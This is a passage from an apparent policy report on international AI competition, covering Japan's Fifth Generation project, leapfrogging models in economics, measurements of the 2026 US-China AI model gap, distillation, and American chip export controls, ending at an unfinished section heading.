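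The British government didn't know how much Japan was spending when it responded to the Fifth Generation project. In the House of Lords on 28 April 1983, Lord Trefgarne said he had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey committee's report, but was sure the expenditure was "fairly substantial" (Hansard 1983). The same debate casts doubt on Garvey's claim that the size of Strategic Computing inspired ESPRIT. Trefgarne told the Lords that British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT, six months before DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing. The Community's ministers adopted ESPRIT's first full phase in February 1984, according to the *Council Decision of 11 April 1988*.

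The American military also had its own reasons. The executive summary of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) argues that existing computers could not adapt to surprises in battle, and proposes an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. It does not mention Japan. So the Japanese project probably made such programmes easier to fund, but some of them might have gone ahead without it.

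The rivals also cooperated. In the Lords debate, Lord Avebury asked whether Britain might work with Japan on particular projects, and Trefgarne replied that the government had not ruled it out but had no such plans. Hansard (1985) records that by October 1985 an Alvey group had visited ICOT and a delegation from ICOT's management committee was touring Britain. In 1987 the US National Science Foundation began paying for American researchers to work at ICOT, and Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, describes being the first to go. ICOT's work may have been easier to share because it was far from any product.

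### Why Japan did not take the lead

ICOT met its main technical target. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) put the speed of its parallel machine at about 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. ICOT's theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and it solved some open problems about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The manufacturers lost interest because customers had nothing they wanted to run on the machines and almost nobody outside the project programmed the way it did.

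The special hardware soon lost its advantage too. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, explains that the major programs ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few outsiders could use them. ICOT adapted these programs to ordinary computers in a two-year follow-on project. A workstation from the American company DEC then made 3.7 million inferences a second in KL1. About forty of these workstations would have matched the 150 million of ICOT's parallel machine, ignoring the time lost in coordinating them. ICOT had built machines for one kind of program while companies were improving general-purpose chips for a much larger market.

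A committee organised by MITI concluded that the results had academic value but were too far from the market for companies to commercialise within a few years. The yearly budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993, and MITI gave the software away. *The New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the government would give it to foreigners too (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

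Reviewers disagreed about whether MITI could have chosen better. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thinks that nobody can plan ten years of basic research, and that fixed milestones kept ICOT from changing direction. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, defends the choice of logic. He argues that there was no alternative in 1982, with neural networks "a good seven years away". Neural networks are the basis of today's AI, but they took much longer than seven years to dominate the field. Both reviewers may be right. Logic was a reasonable first choice, but the fixed milestones made it too hard to abandon.

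The programmes set up in response did not produce a winner either. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA spent over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, before the programme collapsed. Roland and Shiman (2002) found in *Strategic Computing* that even people who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements. By the late 1980s many buyers of expert systems were disappointed with them.

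A country can benefit from a technology without leading in it, as Japan did with expert systems. In 1994, Feigenbaum told an audience in San Francisco that Japanese companies had mastered these systems and used them without much fuss. One company, Sekisui, estimated that it saved about $8 million a year, according to the Stanford University News Service.

### The Brezis–Krugman–Tsiddon model

MITI had abandoned an established technology for one that was worse at first but might become better later. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) shows how a follower can overtake a leader this way, and why the leader might let it happen.

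Their model has two countries with equal workforces, each of which can produce food or manufactures. They are equally good at producing food, but each gets better at manufacturing with practice. A country's productivity in manufactures, *A*, rises with the total it has made so far, but each further unit adds less. Companies in one country learn from one another but not from companies abroad.

Suppose the leader is so much better at manufactures that it makes all of them, while the follower produces all the food. Let *μ* be the share of world spending that goes on manufactures. The leader's workers earn that share and the follower's workers earn the rest, so the ratio of their wages is

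*w*/*w*\* = *μ*/(1 − *μ*)

If manufactures account for 60 percent of spending, the leader's wage is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the follower's. The leader's productivity lead keeps growing as it gains experience, but the wage ratio stays at 1.5 because the gains lower the price of manufactures, which benefits workers in both countries. The follower cannot break into manufacturing, but it is not getting poorer.

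Now a new way of making manufactures arrives. With equal experience it is better than the old one, but nobody has any experience of it yet. Say the leader pays $15 an hour and the follower $10, and an hour's work in the leader's factories yields 100 units with the old technology. The follower has had less practice and would get only 50. The table gives the labour cost of one unit:

| | In the leader | In the follower |
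|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| New technology, starting at 80 units an hour | 18.75 cents | 12.5 cents |
| New technology, starting at 60 units an hour | 25 cents | 16.7 cents |

If the new technology starts at 80 units, the leader's companies reject it because it would raise their costs from 15 cents to 18.75. A company in the follower country can adopt it and undercut them at 12.5 cents. If it starts at 60, nobody adopts it, since even the follower's cheap labour can't get the cost below 15 cents. Writing *A*₁ for the leader's present productivity and *A*₂(0) for the new technology's productivity at the start, leapfrogging can begin only if

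(1 − *μ*)/*μ* < *A*₂(0)/*A*₁ < 1

If manufactures take 60 percent of spending (*μ* = 0.6), the new technology must start at between 67 and 100 percent of the leader's productivity. If they take only 55 percent, the wage gap is smaller, the lower limit rises to 82 percent, and the follower rejects the technology that starts at 80 percent.

The follower enters manufacturing on a small scale at first. The wage ratio drops at once from 1.5 to 100/80, or 1.25, and a tenth of the follower's workers move from food into manufacturing. The follower overtakes the leader only if the new technology improves quickly with practice while the old one has little room left to improve. If the follower's productivity then grows by 5 percent a year and the leader's by 1 percent, the two are level after about six years, and the follower becomes the main manufacturer. After about 16 years it is 1.5 times as productive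 as the former leader, which now has the lower wages and could adopt the next new technology first.

In the model, the leading country's companies reject a technology that they know will be better in the end, because no company gains by going first. Whatever one company learns, its domestic competitors learn too, so each does better to keep the old method until the new one is cheaper. Brezis and colleagues point out that a government could make the whole country better off by subsidising the switch, though they don't pursue the idea.

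Under the theory, leapfrogging requires four conditions. The wage gap between the leading country and its challenger must be large, the new technology must at first look unproductive to people who have mastered the old one, experience with the old must be of little help with the new, and the new must eventually be much better. The main historical example is the Netherlands, which led in shipping, banking and trade in the eighteenth century and had higher wages than England. The Dutch saw little to gain from cotton spinning, and the English took it up.

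They also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States. By the figures they used, Japanese output per person rose from 18 percent of the American level in 1950 to 73 percent in 1979. But Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, and its output per person, measured at common prices, has never reached the American level.

The model can explain part of this. As Japan caught up, its wages rose, so its companies lost the low-wage advantage that would have made an unproductive new technology worth adopting. The model fits the history of computing less well, because the United States, the high-wage leader, adopted personal computers and the internet early and benefited greatly from them.

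The Fifth Generation project looks like the subsidy that Brezis and colleagues mention, since MITI paid for the early period in which the new machines were worse than the old ones. The project failed to meet the last of the four conditions because logic machines did not improve faster than ordinary computers. The model assumes that everybody knows which technology will win, but a real government has to guess.

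### When a follower gives up

Economists had already studied leapfrogging between companies, usually as a race for a patent. The companies in these models keep what they learn and plan ahead, so they have different reasons for falling behind. An established company may hesitate because a new product would replace its own. If it earns 6 from the old product and could earn 10 from the new one, it gains only 4 by innovating, while a newcomer gains 10. Brezis and colleagues cite Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 result that the established company will still innovate first if everything is certain. Reinganum showed a year later that it may make less effort than its rivals if success is uncertain.

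Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole asked in 1983 when a small lead is enough to end a race between two companies. If each company can see the other's progress and the one in front can always stay in front, the follower will lose however hard it tries, so it gives up immediately and the leader can slow down. Economists call this preemption. Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for a race with a fixed finish line in which chance plays no part.

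Luck can keep the follower in. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough to win a prize worth 12, and each month of work costs 1. If every month of work is certain to produce a breakthrough, a follower who needs two will lose and should stop now. But suppose each month brings each competitor a breakthrough with a probability of one half, and a coin toss settles ties. The follower's prospects are then:

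| Breakthroughs the follower needs | Chance of winning if it stays in | Expected gain, prize of 12 | Expected gain, prize of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.67 | 16.67 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.22 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.26 | 0.07 |

With a prize of 12, a follower who needs two breakthroughs barely has reason to continue, and one who needs three should give up. In 1987 Harris and Vickers modelled uncertain races like this in which the competitors choose how hard to work. They found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

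The last column matters for states. A company that drops out of a patent race loses only the prize, but a state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage expects losing to leave it worse off than before. If winning is worth 12 and losing is worth −24, the difference is 36, and even a follower that needs three breakthroughs should keep going. So the belief that AGI would bring total dominance makes it much harder for a leader to discourage its rival by getting ahead.

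Hidden progress also weakens preemption. If the leader learns of the follower's work only after a delay, the follower can overtake it with a burst of effort before the leader reacts, and the former leader may then give up. Knowing this, the leader can't safely slow down. A leader in such a race could have reason to want inspections, and a follower who hopes to pass unnoticed could have reason to refuse them.

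In all these models a competitor can only race or drop out, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model allows rivals to slow down together.

### Leadership that keeps changing hands

In Brezis and colleagues' model, each change of lead requires a new technology that comes from outside the model. *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa, 2014) shows that two countries can keep exchanging the lead without such an outside event.

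In Furukawa's model, the leader is whichever country produces the most innovations. Each country builds up knowledge from its own innovations and from those that foreign companies bring when they set up production there. If innovation is not profitable enough, only the leader innovates, and the follower can at most become as innovative by learning from it. If innovation is profitable enough, both countries innovate, and the follower learns from its own work as well as from the leader's larger output. When knowledge crosses borders easily enough, the follower can then pass the leader. The former leader now has more to learn than its rival, and the lead can go back and forth forever.

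This suggests that copying alone won't give a country the lead. It also means that an industry profitable enough to support researchers in two countries is less likely to have a permanent leader.

The model fits AI only loosely, because each period lasts about 20 years and companies don't respond strategically to one another. In *Innovation and Imitation*, Benhabib, Brunet and Hager (2020) find that when a small number of companies innovate and imitate at random, the gap between the best and the worst fluctuates and occasionally becomes large. With only a few companies at the frontier, a change in the gap between two countries could therefore be due to luck.

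### How well the theory fits frontier AI

The weakest assumption of Brezis and colleagues, when applied to AI, is that companies gain nothing from learning first. AI companies spend heavily for years on methods that are not yet profitable because they expect to keep at least part of the benefit through secrecy, speed or a head start in hiring. A leading laboratory can also have a small team try a new method while everyone else keeps improving the old one, whereas a cotton mill might have to choose between them. The leader is therefore less likely to miss a new technology than the model implies.

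A single company can still be leapfrogged, as Google was when OpenAI overtook it with the transformer. This may be because Google already had a very profitable search business. According to the patent literature, an established company gains less than a newcomer from a product that replaces its own.

Wages are also a poor guide to the cost of building a frontier model, because much of that cost is chips and electricity, and the best researchers are expensive everywhere. But the argument works for any difference in costs. Suppose training a model by the established method costs an American company 100 and a Chinese company 180, because the Chinese company can't buy the best chips. A new method that needs different chips and costs either company 130 would attract the Chinese company but not the American one. If the new method then improved faster, the shortage would have pushed the follower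 towards the better technology. If it didn't, the follower would be in much the same position as ICOT with its logic machines.

The assumption that knowledge stays inside a country is only partly true of AI. Brezis and colleagues defend it by arguing that practical knowledge is hard to write down and passes mostly between people who meet. Some AI knowledge is like this, such as how to keep a training run on many thousands of chips from failing. But researchers publish papers and change countries, and anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, as DeepSeek did with Meta's Llama. This makes it harder for a leader to lock in its position. It also makes it harder for a follower that overtakes the leader to stay ahead, because the former leader can copy the new method. Furukawa's model is closer to AI in this respect. Brezis and colleagues say it might be better to model regions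 or cities than countries, which for AI would mean places like the San Francisco Bay Area.

The chance of leapfrogging therefore depends largely on whether experience with the old technology helps with the new one. People skilled at writing rules for expert systems had little advantage when neural networks took over. Today's leaders own huge numbers of chips and the data centres to run them, which would be useful for almost any method that needs a lot of computation. A new method that only used the chips better would probably strengthen whoever has the most of them. A method that needed far less compute, or a very different kind of chip, would threaten the leader more.

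## The gap between American and Chinese AI models

In December 2026, American companies offer the most capable AI models on the market, and a Chinese company offers the most capable open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Most estimates from 2026 put China three to eight months behind, though by one widely quoted measure the two countries are almost level.

### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3.1 Pro

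In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, in China. Two months later China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. It called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets covered research and industry, and the plan set no date for AGI.

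When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything comparable. The search company Baidu brought out a rival chatbot in March 2023, but OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. That 14-month lag is the longest Epoch has recorded.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, the previous September. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 lagged o1 by 130 days. Epoch AI (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. After R1's release,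 investors began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had assumed, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 mattered less in practice, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

Other Chinese companies soon released strong models too. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model up to then. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

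Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that America led by six to 12 months. Moonshot's own results were more modest than that headline, with K3 beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 published benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

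K3 was also much weaker at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it jointly, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the code behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

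In October Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks by trial and error. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that this put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with 53 each. Six weeks later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by then, but Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the index from time to time, so the two figures may not be comparable.

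### Votes

Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

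The percentage means very little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though no votes had changed. The 39-point gap is more meaningful. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, it implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), which corresponds to at least 85 percent. So Chinese models have become much better at giving answers that people like.

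Votes are a poor way to tell strong models apart, however. Epoch AI notes that voters also preferred GPT-5 to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini about 56 percent of the time, although the small model does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Most users probably don't ask questions hard enough to show the difference. This helps explain why Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

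Other percentages have the same weakness. Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 10 to 15 percent for the year to spring 2026, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October.

### Composite indices and private tests

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago American models were last no better than the best Chinese model of that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The average includes the slow start in 2023 and 2024. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. For 2026, the closest equivalent is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, since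 nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In that comparison, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January.

The US government's figure of eight months is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

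*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It then rescales the abilities so that 400 points again mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time.

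DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with models that were only two months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Share of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
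| Software (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

All three models score near the top of the public mathematics test, so it barely distinguishes them. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data, and companies choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure harder to dismiss. But CAISI is part of the US government, and outsiders cannot check the results of a private test.

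The estimated gap also changes with each release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, about equal to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. At hacking, it rated the model about equal to Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Raschka's figure of three months is based on an Artificial Analysis index whose scores are comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. A closed model, Fable 5.1, had first reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Raschka compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, so a better closed Chinese model could only shorten China's lag.

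When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Any such lag grows by a day each day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so a government could pick whichever date suits its argument. The lag also depends on whether it is measured to the release of the weights or to the first sale of access. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

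Nobody outside the companies knows when they first had these models working. If, for example, Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro working 20 days before selling it, the real lag would be 52 + 60 − 20 = 92 days. American companies may well hold models back for longer than Chinese ones, in which case every public measurement understates China's lag.

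The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for reasoning about pictures of half-built IKEA furniture. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

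| Open-weight models in 2026 | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average from January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September | 7 months |

The lag can shrink even when the follower isn't catching up. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can. If both sides progressed twice as fast and this ratio stayed the same, the lag would fall to 2.2 months. Faster progress on both sides could explain some of the fall from seven months to three or four. UK AISI's figure for the lag in hacking, which was between six and ten months through most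 of 2025, has also fallen.

### What lets a follower close in

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI.

Developers behind the frontier can catch up more easily because any given capability takes less computing power over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer match the best models from a year earlier or less. Companies also learn from one another's papers, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, as Soviet physicists knew after the first American hydrogen bomb. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program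 AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

Open weights save even more work, but leading developers can learn from them too. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, favours the follower more. The company puts a great many questions to the better model and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek tried this with R1 as the teacher and smaller models from the Qwen family, made by Alibaba, as pupils:

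| Model | Parameters in use | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large pupil | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small pupil | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but less than half of its ability in science, so distillation works better for narrow skills than for broad knowledge. Only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios made the same accusation against Moonshot, and according to The Decoder, K3's weakness at hacking is consistent with it. A possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so there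 would be fewer answers about hacking to train on. This is suggestive but far from proof, since Moonshot may have given hacking less attention.

So far the movement of researchers has probably helped the United States more than China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

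Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company manage with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Suppose, for illustration, that the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, that each side's compute triples every year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Each side can then do nine times as much every year, and the follower reaches the leader's present level after 12.6 months. If distillation and copying cut the compute the follower needs to a third, the lag is 6.6 months. A tenfold difference in compute can therefore coexist with a lag of about half a year under these assumed growth rates.

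### What lets a leader pull away

In the same calculation, if the leader's advantage in compute grew from tenfold to thirtyfold, the lag would go back up from 6.6 months to 12.6. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs, so a company with more compute can try more ideas. A follower that learns of a new method on the day of its release may still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving its own.

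In April 2026 Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the gap between the two countries would narrow much within two or three years. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying the gap might be widening. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out later that year and count against this forecast, though not decisively. Mozilla recorded a gap of five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, compared with an average of eight earlier in the year.

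Leaders have better models and more chips to run them on, and can also use AI to speed up AI research, so their lead could grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI called this effect perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected it to become so within a few years. By 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, took recent assessments to mean that the most advanced AI might arrive sooner than people had thought.

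When a leader sells its best model, Chinese researchers can use it for their own work and train on its answers. Keeping the model private would prevent both, but the leader would lose sales. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the AI capabilities China would have anyway, from its own chips, researchers and data, from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. Nobody has a good estimate of the proportions. If a large share comes from the United States, a leader that slowed down would slow its follower too, and today's lag in months would not reliably show how long the follower would take to catch up.

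### Who leads on what

The best model is only one part of a country's position. AI News and ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026) report the AI Index's figures for investment, research and robots, which the table sets beside the other parts:

| | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | United States | 50 top-tier models in 2025, against China's 30 |
| Open-weight models | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 points, Amazon Ergo at 323 |
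| AI chips | United States | Developers prefer American chips where they can get them |
| Private investment | United States | $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion |
| Publications | China | More papers and citations, and 41 of the 100 most cited papers in 2024 |
| Patents | Divided | China receives more, but American patents get over half of all citations |
| Industrial robots | China | 54 percent of those installed worldwide in 2024 |
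| Power supply | China | Generates more than twice as much electricity |

The investment figures exaggerate the American lead because they leave out the Chinese state's investment funds. Epoch AI finds that Chinese chips are getting closer to American chips in their specifications but have unstable, badly documented software. The electricity figures cover the whole country, and data centres use only a small part of the total. The total still matters because China can connect a large new data centre with less strain on its grid than the United States can.

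### Ding's argument for adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to who is first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power slowly, as they spread through the whole economy. The country that adopts them most widely gains the most, even if another country made the breakthroughs. Ding contrasts this with the older view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits.

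Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War and had excellent scientists, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the United States' large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could put machine tools to use in one industry after another. Similarly, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but the United States trained more software engineers and used computers in more places.

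A country with a weaker model could gain more from AI if it adopts it more widely. In a hypothetical case, the leader's AI raises a firm's output by 50 percent and the follower's by 45 percent. If a fifth of the leader's economy uses AI and two fifths of the follower's does, the leader's total output rises by 10 percent and the follower's by 18 percent.

People who take up Ding's argument often assume that China adopts technology faster than the United States, and the robot figures support this for manufacturing. Ding himself, however, argued in a 2023 article that China is much weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it. If that is still true, the measurements above make China look stronger than it is.

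AGI might not follow the pattern of electricity. In Ding's cases, a shortage of skilled people, who take years to train, slowed adoption. AGI could by definition do most of their thinking, so a country that had it could run more copies instead of training a generation of engineers. A short lead would then matter more, because three months is less than 1 percent of an adoption that takes 30 years but an eighth of one that takes two.

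Ding's side can answer that AGI would not remove every bottleneck. Factories would still need machines and electricity, hospitals would still need permission to change how they work, and each copy of the AI would need chips to run on. The United States leads in chips, and China leads in robots and electricity. If these bottlenecks limited adoption more than skills did, a country could reach AGI a few months after its rival and still benefit more from it.

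## American controls on AI chips and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead in AI by limiting how much computing power China can get. It restricts exports of the fastest AI chips and of the machines that make them. People disagree about how well the controls work, because Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their models got much closer to the best American models while the controls were in force. Both governments have also started trading export controls for concessions, which makes it harder to keep the controls in place long enough to preserve a lead.

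### Why chips are a point of control

Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from two South Korean companies and an American one.

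Most of these companies are outside the United States, but they use American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers a chip made in Taiwan with American machines or software. Washington has also relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to pass their own controls on the lithography machines.

A ban on selling chipmaking machines to China makes it much harder for the country to replace banned chips with its own. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC does. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Chinese-made replacements for these machines only after 2030.

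### From the A100 to the H200

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it to China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100, which became the H800. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed one if they packed that performance into a small enough area. Nvidia then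 designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 but faster memory than the H100, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

| Chip | TPP | American controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025, sales allowed again from July 2025 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
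| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | About 7,900 | None (Chinese chip) |

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing of AI chip exports to the whole world. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and China remained barred from buying. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule by 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and American partners had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

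The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. It let them resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, with the government taking 25 percent.

Under the rule for these sales, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials review licence applications case by case, where previously they presumed they would refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of any one product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

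### The rule of November 2026

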